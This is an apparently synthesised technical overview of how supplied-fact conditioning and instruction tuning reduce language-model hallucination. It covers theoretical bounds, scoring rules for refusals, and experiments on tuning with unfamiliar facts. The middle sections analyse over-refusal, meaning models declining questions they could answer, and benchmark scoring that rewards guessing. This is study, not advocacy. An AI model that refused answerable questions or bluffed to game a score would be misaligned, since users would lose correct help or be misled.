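# Training Language Models on Supplied Facts and Instructions to Reduce Hallucination, and Where It Fails on Unfamiliar Questions

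## What the two remedies are, and what counts as out of distribution

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it learned from other text. The result is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the text the model is working from. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles when asked for the title of a doctoral dissertation by one of the paper's co-authors.

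Two families of training aim to reduce hallucination. Fact-conditioned generation trains a model to write only what a supplied set of facts supports. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests paired with good responses, so that it answers accurately or says that it does not know. The main question for both is how much of the improvement remains on questions unlike the training examples, which are called out of distribution. Whether a question is out of distribution depends on which round of training is meant, because a model goes through several rounds on quite different material, and a question can resemble the data from one round but not another.

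### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which teaches it language and most of what it can state about the world. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. Spelling follows patterns that a large enough model learns, as OpenAI points out, but no pattern predicts an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact such as a pet's birthday.

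A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models on the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's dates in office and stopped.

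Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual form of instruction tuning. Developers collect requests $x$ with target responses $y$, and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In words, the model learns to imitate the target token by token. The formula takes no account of whether pretraining gave the model any grounds for the target. An obscure birthday and the capital of France are both just strings to reproduce.

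Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked better than the other. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from these pairs without a separate reward model to score responses. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It can therefore use a false answer as an example of what to avoid, which plain imitation cannot do.

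In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a reward model fitted to human comparisons or an automatic check of the answer. The results depend heavily on which responses score well. For example, if a wrong guess and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing is the better policy because a guess is sometimes right.

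*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and SFT, DPO and RL followed. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and everything after them about 9. Days on a cluster are a crude measure, but they show roughly how short tuning is compared with the earlier training that gives the network most of its knowledge.

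### Errors about the world and errors about a text

A factual error is a false statement about the world, while a faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied text does not support. An answer can contain either error without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a true but unfaithful answer: the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) created biography tasks that show the reverse in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, by swapping one famous person for another throughout the supplied facts. One task has Oscar Wilde discovering quantum mechanics, so a biography that is perfectly faithful to the supplied facts contains many factual errors.

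Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination for roughly this distinction, but they define "extrinsic" differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that the source text neither supports nor contradicts, and which may well be true. He and colleagues use the word for output inconsistent with real-world knowledge. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output inconsistent with the model's training data. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 makes a factual error but does not hallucinate if, after the 2024 Paris games, it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

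Benchmarks encode these definitions, so comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions rather than methods, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes.

### What each remedy changes

Without supplied facts, a model samples its response $y$ from $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the request. Fact-conditioned generation samples instead from

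$$P(y \mid x, C),$$

where $C$ is a set of facts that someone, or some retrieval system, has placed in the input. He and colleagues give the strictest version of the task. They break the response down into short checkable claims, $C'$, and compare these with the claims supplied. In their "full" setting the two sets must match, $C' = C$, so the response may neither add nor omit anything. In the "partial" setting $C' \subseteq C$: the model may leave out whatever is irrelevant, as in a summary, but still may not add. Precision, the share of claims in $C'$ that $C$ supports, measures additions. Recall, the share of claims in $C$ that turn up in the response, measures omissions.

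Even with $C$ in the input, $P(y \mid x, C)$ can put substantial probability on claims from outside $C$, because the weights still hold what the model learned in pretraining. Training is meant to shift probability away from those claims. It uses the same methods as any other tuning (He and colleagues use SFT and then a form of DPO), so the two remedies differ less in their algorithms than in what the model is given as input. He and colleagues also require $C$ to be relevant to the request and free of contradictions, but it can still be false, as the Wilde example shows.

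"Fact-conditioned generation" has no single standard definition, and some papers with similar-sounding aims condition on something other than facts. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) conditions on a number $c$ between 0 and 1, the level of factual confidence that the response must reach while staying as informative as possible. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) puts a label for the degree of hallucination in front of each input. These labels supply no facts and are used to make the model select more carefully from what it already has, so the methods are in effect closer to instruction tuning.

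Instruction tuning leaves the input alone and changes the weights behind $P(y \mid x)$. Against hallucination, it is mainly used to train the model to answer when it has the relevant knowledge and decline when it doesn't. Bang and colleagues distinguish refusing when uncertain, which prevents hallucinated content but adds no factual knowledge, from retrieving and supplying documents, which does add it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, similarly distinguish expanding a model's knowledge boundary from improving its awareness of that boundary. They argue that most of the progress on short factual questions has come from expansion, and conjecture that awareness is inherently harder to improve.

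The roles of the two remedies are not strictly separate. Tuning examples can contain new facts, and a model can learn some of them, with side effects. Fact-conditioned generation supplies missing knowledge only if the relevant facts have already been found and included in the prompt.

### Three ways for a question to be hard

"Out of distribution" means unlike the training data, but when a model is trained in several stages, one must also say which stage's data is meant. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to give plausible but false answers outside the pretraining distribution and nonsensical ones outside the tuning distribution. Their experiments concern the first case.

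An unfamiliar question needs knowledge that the model did not acquire in pretraining. It may look exactly like the tuning examples. For example, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is unfamiliar to any model with no usable knowledge of the answer (Michio Sugeno), even if the model was tuned on many other one-line trivia questions. Unfamiliarity depends on the model and comes in degrees. Kang and colleagues estimate it by giving the pretrained model a few worked examples and the question, then measuring how badly it does. For trivia questions, they draw 12 responses and count the wrong ones.

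A question can also differ from the tuning data without asking for anything obscure. Suppose developers tune a model only on one-line trivia in English, and a user then requests a letter in which a seventeenth-century sailor explains to his daughter why the sea is salty. The pretraining data covers the chemistry many times over, but the tuning data contains nothing in this form. If the model was trained to refuse, the most likely failure may be a fluent letter that lacks the caution learned on trivia, rather than nonsense.

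Adversarial questions are written or selected to elicit a false answer. Bang and colleagues give the example "Tell me about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse", to which a model responds by praising the collection of novels at a shop that doesn't exist. This request is also unfamiliar, since no pretraining text could have described the shop. The question "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" is adversarial but concerns familiar facts. Almost any model can state that she won two when asked directly, so the difficulty lies entirely in the false premise.

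The way test questions are selected blurs the boundaries further. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used test of plainly worded questions with one short answer each, including the one about the Rosenblatt award. But the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. The test is therefore adversarial by selection, even though none of its questions is a trick, and a poor score mostly reflects missing knowledge.

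### Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Suppose a model faces $N$ questions, gets $c$ right and $i$ wrong, and declines $a$, so that $N = c + i + a$. In an invented test with $N = 100$, the model gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10 before tuning. After tuning, it gets 50 right and 8 wrong and declines 42.

| Measure | Formula | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
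| Accuracy | $c/N$ | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | $i/N$ | 30% | 8% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | $i/(c+i)$ | 33% | 14% |
| Refusal rate | $a/N$ | 10% | 42% |

The hallucination rate has fallen by almost three quarters, but this could have happened without the model learning any facts. The simplest explanation is that the model still refuses the 10 questions it refused before and now refuses 32 more, of which it had previously answered 22 wrongly and 10 correctly.

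On this account, those 10 are over-refusals, questions the model declined but could have answered correctly, and they make up 17% of the 60 it used to get right. The totals do not prove this. The tuned model attempted only 58 questions, so it must have declined at least 2 of the original 60, and it could have declined as many as 42 of them while getting others right that it used to miss. Over-refusal therefore has to be measured question by question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts a refusal as unnecessary only if the same model has already answered the question correctly in a reference run. The "false refusal rate" in *RefusalBench* (2025) is instead a share of all questions classed as answerable, whether or not the tested model has shown that it can answer them.

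The hallucination rate can fall even if the model has not become good at spotting its own errors. If the model had withheld 32 of its original 90 answers at random, about 11 of them would have been wrong, and the rate would have dropped from 30% to 19%. The error rate among attempted answers would have stayed at 33%. That error rate actually fell to 14%, which is better evidence that the model mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly.

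A model that had gained knowledge without becoming more cautious might give 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and decline 10 questions. It would have more knowledge than the tuned model but hallucinate nearly twice as often, so fewer hallucinations and more knowledge can each occur without the other. The tuned model's drop in accuracy also doesn't mean that it lost knowledge, because it may decline questions it could have answered correctly. A fairer test of knowledge would forbid refusals before and after tuning and compare the number of right answers, with some allowance for lucky guesses.

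Single-number scores do not settle which model is better. Wei and colleagues combine accuracy with accuracy among attempted answers in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) writes as $2c/(2c+2i+a)$. For the invented model, this score barely changes, from 63.2% before tuning to 63.3% after. Wei and colleagues also suggest giving one point for a right answer, none for a refusal and $-p$ for a wrong one. The two versions of the model then tie at $60 - 30p = 50 - 8p$, or $p \approx 0.45$. Anyone who would deduct more than that for a wrong answer should prefer the tuned version.

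The definition of "hallucination rate" varies between papers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. If no answers are partly correct, this rate is $i/(i+a)$, and the invented model's rate falls from 75% to 16%, compared with 30% to 8% in the table. Papers also classify responses differently. Wei and colleagues mark a false answer as wrong however heavily the model hedges it, while Yona and colleagues propose using "hallucination" only for errors delivered with confidence.

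Real figures can look much like the invented ones, as in the SimpleQA results OpenAI reported for two of its 2025 models. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Its hallucination rate was about a third of the older model's, with slightly lower accuracy, but it still got 54% of the questions it attempted wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one change in training.

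## Theory: what training can and cannot remove

A model pretrained on perfectly true text will still state falsehoods. OpenAI proves this using an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that writes text can also serve as a sorter. One that matched its training text without ever writing a falsehood would sort almost perfectly, but for some kinds of fact no good sorter exists.

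### From sorting statements to writing them

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible strings, made up of valid strings $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. Pretraining produces a model $\hat{p}$, another distribution over $\mathcal{X}$, whose error rate is $\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$.

In the sorting task, an examiner tosses a fair coin. On heads the examiner draws a string from $p$, and on tails picks an error uniformly at random. The sorter has to tell which it was. To make a sorter out of the language model, look up $\hat{p}(x)$ and accept the string $x$ as valid if this probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the probability that the sorter gets it wrong. OpenAI's bound is

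$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of strings above the cutoff. So $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes strings from $\mathcal{A}$ and how often the training text contains them.

The proof handles wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid strings separately. If the sorter accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the examiner draws it with probability only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. If the sorter rejects many valid strings, a lot of the training text lies below the cutoff, and the model must put the same total probability there, to within $\delta$.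 Each valid string below the cutoff has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they hold at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, and the rest must be on errors.

For example, if the training data never gives a person's birthday, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. The sorter rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. No date is above the cutoff, so $\delta = 0$ and the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.73%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

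A model with a large $\delta$ can make few errors without violating the bound. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, but if nine in ten training examples answer their question, its $\delta$ is 0.9 and the bound drops to zero. Pretraining discourages a large $\delta$. It minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, and $\delta$ is the size of this loss's slope as one scales the probabilities of all strings above the cutoff up or down. A model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling these probabilities, so a well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$.

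### Facts that appear once

How high the floor is depends on how much the training data leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data itself, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once approximates the probability that the next draw will be something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

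OpenAI applies this to "arbitrary facts", where each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples, and let $m$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Then for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

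$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The main step in the proof is that the trained model cannot depend on answers missing from its data. One can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn after training ended, so on average the sorter does no better on them than a coin toss.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With $\delta = 0$, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19% for a billion training examples but less than 8% for a million, so the rule of thumb is only accurate for large training sets.

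This floor uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts the model never saw, and the model can still get the once-seen facts right. OpenAI describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in the data, including those seen once, and guesses uniformly when it answers the rest. Its error rate is at most about $\mathrm{sr}$, so nobody could prove a much higher floor under these assumptions.

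A model may make errors on facts that are in the data because it is too weak for the task. Old trigram models chose each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability both times. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it errs half the time on average. A better model can remove this kind of error. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

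### What "calibrated" assumes

The floor from once-seen facts first appeared in earlier work by two of the same authors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that generates text without any prompt. They took the idea of calibration from weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance. For a language model, let $g(y)$ be the probability that it generates a claim $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability of that claim in the text distribution. The model is calibrated if, for every $z$,

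$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\,[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,] = z.$$

In words, the claims that the model generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in natural text. This is a weak requirement, and a model that gives every claim the same probability meets it. It also differs from the everyday sense of calibration, in which a model that is "80% sure" is right 80% of the time. GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before RL and less closely afterwards. This fits the theory, but Kalai and Vempala note that they study a different kind of calibration.

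Their simplest bound holds with probability at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in $n$ training documents, $F$ is the set of true claims and $H$ the set of false ones. They assume a world that doesn't change, training data without errors, and at most one fact per document. They also assume that unseen claims are all equally likely to be true, which is the assumption doing most of the work.

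The theory fits some facts much better than others. Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about what somebody had for lunch, where, and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it reports. References to published articles tend to appear several times, so the theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent them, although they are notorious for doing so. The theory doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala say that the result does not make hallucination inevitable, because tuning can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI's later proof also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know", and requires the model to match its training text only at one probability cutoff.

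Would it be enough to give up calibration, then? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that it would not. They look at the innovation rate $g(U)$, the probability that a model outputs a statement from $U$, the set of statements absent from its training data. If at most $K$ statements are true, then for any $\varepsilon$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$,

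$$g(H) \;\geq\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right).$$

For example, if the ratio $K/|U|$ is one in a thousand, with 95% probability at least 98% of the new statements are false. The formula does not include calibration, and within this framework a model can avoid errors entirely only by never producing anything new.

That sounds worse than it is, because the framework again treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so a correct sum that nobody has written down before would count as a lucky guess. Das and Srivastava also trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But the judges, one human and four LLMs, were asked only whether a text was or could be a review, which tests coherence more than truth. The result does clarify that tuning must stop a model from inventing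 arbitrary claims, and that making it less calibrated is not enough by itself. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination even while a model continues to innovate.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, which covers every computable model regardless of its architecture or training. They define a formal world in which a function $f$ gives each input string exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one input.

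The proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models, in all their stages of training, as $\hat{h}_0, \hat{h}_1, \hat{h}_2, \ldots$ and the possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. Define $f(s_i)$ to be some string other than $\hat{h}_i(s_i)$. The first model is then wrong about the first input, the second about the second, and so on. If $f(s_i)$ differs from the outputs of all the models up to $\hat{h}_i$ on $s_i$, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The same construction works for any single computable model, treated as a list of one.

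In this world, the correct answers depend on what the models answer. If model number 7 answers question number 7 with "Paris", the construction makes "Paris" wrong. This does not show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France, or about any other question whose answer was settled before the model was asked. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, which include ordinary factual questions. The proof is more relevant to problems beyond that power. For instance, listing every string of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$, so a model limited to polynomial time must fail for large $n$.

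The argument is also weak for models that may decline to answer. Under the strict definition, "I don't know" is a mismatch with $f$ like any other wrong output. Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion, allowing that a model may refuse any number of questions and that one that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain only that a model that answers some unseen question will hallucinate in *some* formal world. But this is true of correct answers too, since one can always define a world in which they are wrong. OpenAI's counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would be of limited use but would not hallucinate, because it says "I don't know" to everything it can't answer with them.

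### When a model should answer

If a model may decline, it needs a rule for when to do so, and the best rule depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one loses $b$, and declining earns $c$, with $a + b > 0$. (These letters now stand for points, not for numbers of responses, and $c$ is negative if the scorer penalises refusals.) A model with probability $q$ of being right expects $qa - (1-q)b$ from answering and $c$ from declining. Answering is better when

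$$qa - (1-q)b > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{b + c}{a + b}.$$

When only accuracy counts, $b = c = 0$ and the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. OpenAI found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on such tests reward them for guessing. Search does not fix this, because the same scoring still favours a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

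OpenAI proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Putting $a = 1$, $c = 0$ and $b = t/(1-t)$ into the rule gives

$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1 + t/(1-t)} = t,$$

so the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (OpenAI's paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) At an 80% chance of being right, answering is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, and at 70% it is worth $-0.2$. A scorer could get the same threshold without penalties by giving 0.75 points for declining.

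The rule also explains why the model scored the same before and after tuning in the invented 100-question test when the penalty was about 0.45. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 31%. On the simplest account, the tuned model withheld 32 answers, of which 10 (also 31%) would have been right.

### How much of this applies after tuning

OpenAI's bound holds for any distribution over responses, including a tuned model's, but it is informative only when $\delta$ is small. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, but RL can reward a model for moving away from the training text, so a tuned model can have a large $\delta$ and few errors without contradicting the theorem. Das and Srivastava's bound does not weaken as $\delta$ grows, but it limits only models that still make new, arbitrary claims. The diagonal argument holds however much a model is tuned, but it does not imply errors on ordinary questions.

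The theoretical limits apply less clearly when a model generates text from supplied facts. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict or go beyond a supplied text, since unsupported responses can be discarded if responses can be checked against the source. Xu and colleagues likewise say that their theorem for all computable models does not apply when a model receives outside knowledge. Neither point shows that models will be faithful in practice.

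Models also make errors that have little to do with missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after a description in which one fact ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of commercial models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the prompt gave only the names. Models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that a more frequent association can outweigh the correct one. However, they assume that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the test results are better evidence than the theorem.

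None of these results guarantees that a threshold learned on one set of questions will hold on another. OpenAI's theorem with prompts takes training and test prompts from the same distribution. The paper names distribution shift as a source of error, with the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", but proves nothing about it. The break-even rule takes $q$ as given, but a real model has to estimate it. Suppose a model follows the 75% rule and is right on 80% of the trivia questions where it estimates an 80% chance of being right. On an unfamiliar subject, it may make the same estimate and be right only 40% of the time. It would then lose 1.4 points per answer on average, even though it still followed the rule.

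Training may not teach the intended rule. For example, a model might be trained on trivia questions that it gets wrong for obscure people and right for everyone else. It could learn to decline when its own chance of being right is low, or to decline short questions about obscure people. Both policies earn the same score on every training question, so the reward does not favour the first. They produce different behaviour only on other kinds of request, such as a speech in honour of an obscure person, where the second policy would let the model invent a life story.

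## Controlled experiments: what unfamiliar facts in the tuning data do

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a system to copy what a demonstrator does. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, that this copying can cause hallucination. Suppose the target answer to the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt award is "Michio Sugeno". A model that has the fact in its weights can lower its loss by retrieving it, but a model that lacks the fact is rewarded simply for producing a name. After thousands of such examples, the model has learned to give an answer whether or not it has grounds for one.

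Conversely, if the person writing an example doesn't know the answer and writes "I don't know", the example trains a model that has learned the answer to withhold it. The right target answer therefore depends on what the particular model has already learned, which the writer can't see. The same careful, correct answers could be good training data for a large model but bad for a small one.

The behaviour cloning claim is that a model will guess at questions it can't answer instead of declining. But much of the experimental work on unfamiliar tuning facts measured whether the model still correctly answers questions it used to get right.

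### Learning facts the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, started with the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns facts from Wikidata into short questions such as "Where was X born?" To find out which facts the model could already recall, they tested it on each question under ten prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four levels by how reliably the model recalled them.

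| Level | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
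| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Most facts in the bottom level, Unknown, do seem to be unknown to the model. Whatever Gekhman and colleagues tuned the model on, it never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right afterwards. The grading required an exact match with the reference answer, which is a little harsh, since ten of 100 answers marked wrong were paraphrases or gave a different level of detail.

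They then built tuning sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts from 0% to 100% and keeping the mix of question types the same. They trained on each set for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data), long enough for the model to memorise all of it. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the tuning and test questions, so tuning could hardly supply answers to the test. Any difference in test accuracy between two tuned models must therefore come almost entirely from facts the model had before tuning.

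Gekhman and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before tuning. The experiment gives the model no way to decline to answer, except in one variant.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. When training stopped there, the Unknown examples were almost harmless, and training without them gave nearly the same test accuracy.

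The damage came with longer training. After 50 epochs, models tuned on more Unknown facts did clearly worse, while models tuned only on Known examples had hardly declined. The model tuned only on Unknown facts did worst. Its overall test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%, and its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which it had answered correctly under every prompt before tuning, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

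Gekhman and colleagues pooled the results from all tuning sets and epochs and fitted a straight-line relationship:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the tuning set, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. This explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. Each additional tenth of the tuning set that the model memorises as new facts costs about 0.8 points, and each additional tenth of Known facts gains about 0.7.

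Accuracy also dropped by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question that were absent from the tuning data, including "Who founded X?", compared with up to 14 points on the kinds the model was tuned on. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the behaviour cloning explanation. Learning an obscure town's location has no obvious bearing on knowing who founded a company, so they think the model is learning a general habit of answering without grounds.

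Early stopping is an easy remedy, but Gekhman and colleagues expect it to work less well when developers tune a model on many tasks whose best stopping points differ. They tested only one model, on one-line answers.

### Protecting the facts that a model already has

A later study by Kaplan, Gekhman and a different group of colleagues, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), treats the lost answers as ordinary forgetting. New material overwriting old is a familiar problem in continual learning, the branch of machine learning about training on one thing after another. The researchers tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They tested it on other HighlyKnown facts, so every error meant the model had lost something it had known well.

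Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the tuning set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

To prevent the loss, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on the known facts, froze a copy of it as a "teacher", and continued training on the full set while penalising the model for drifting away from the teacher's predictions. The loss is

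$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\mathrm{teacher}}_j/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\theta}_j/\tau)\Big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. In the second, $z_j$ is the list of scores a model gives every possible token at position $j$, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and $M$ is the set of positions in the training example. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens.

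With this loss, held-out accuracy ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under standard SFT. Four methods that restrain the weights instead of the predictions did much worse, with held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. In a follow-up on invented place names, Kaplan and colleagues needed to preserve the teacher's predictions for only its 76 most probable tokens at each position. Preserving them for 76 random tokens had no effect, so the loss apparently has to preserve the teacher's predictions for the plausible candidates.

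Developers who want to teach a format but no new facts have the simpler option of training only the model's attention parts. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which stores much of what the model knows. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. Training only the feed-forward parts caused almost the same amount of forgetting as training the whole model.

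The paper is inconsistent about how much to rely on this. According to an appendix on two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, and only one of the four attention matrices must be trained. But on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training all four worked slightly better than training any one. Self-distillation looks more dependable. It kept held-out accuracy at about 95% on the larger models, while accuracy fell to 85% or 86% with standard SFT.

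Tuning only on well-known facts has a drawback too. In the small model, it cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to 5%, whereas the mixed tuning set left it at 14%. Gekhman and colleagues had already found that MaybeKnown facts were better tuning data than HighlyKnown ones. A model tuned on MaybeKnown facts answered 43.6% of all test questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown, and nearly all the gain was on partly known facts. These results complicate the obvious remedy of filtering out facts the model doesn't reliably get right.

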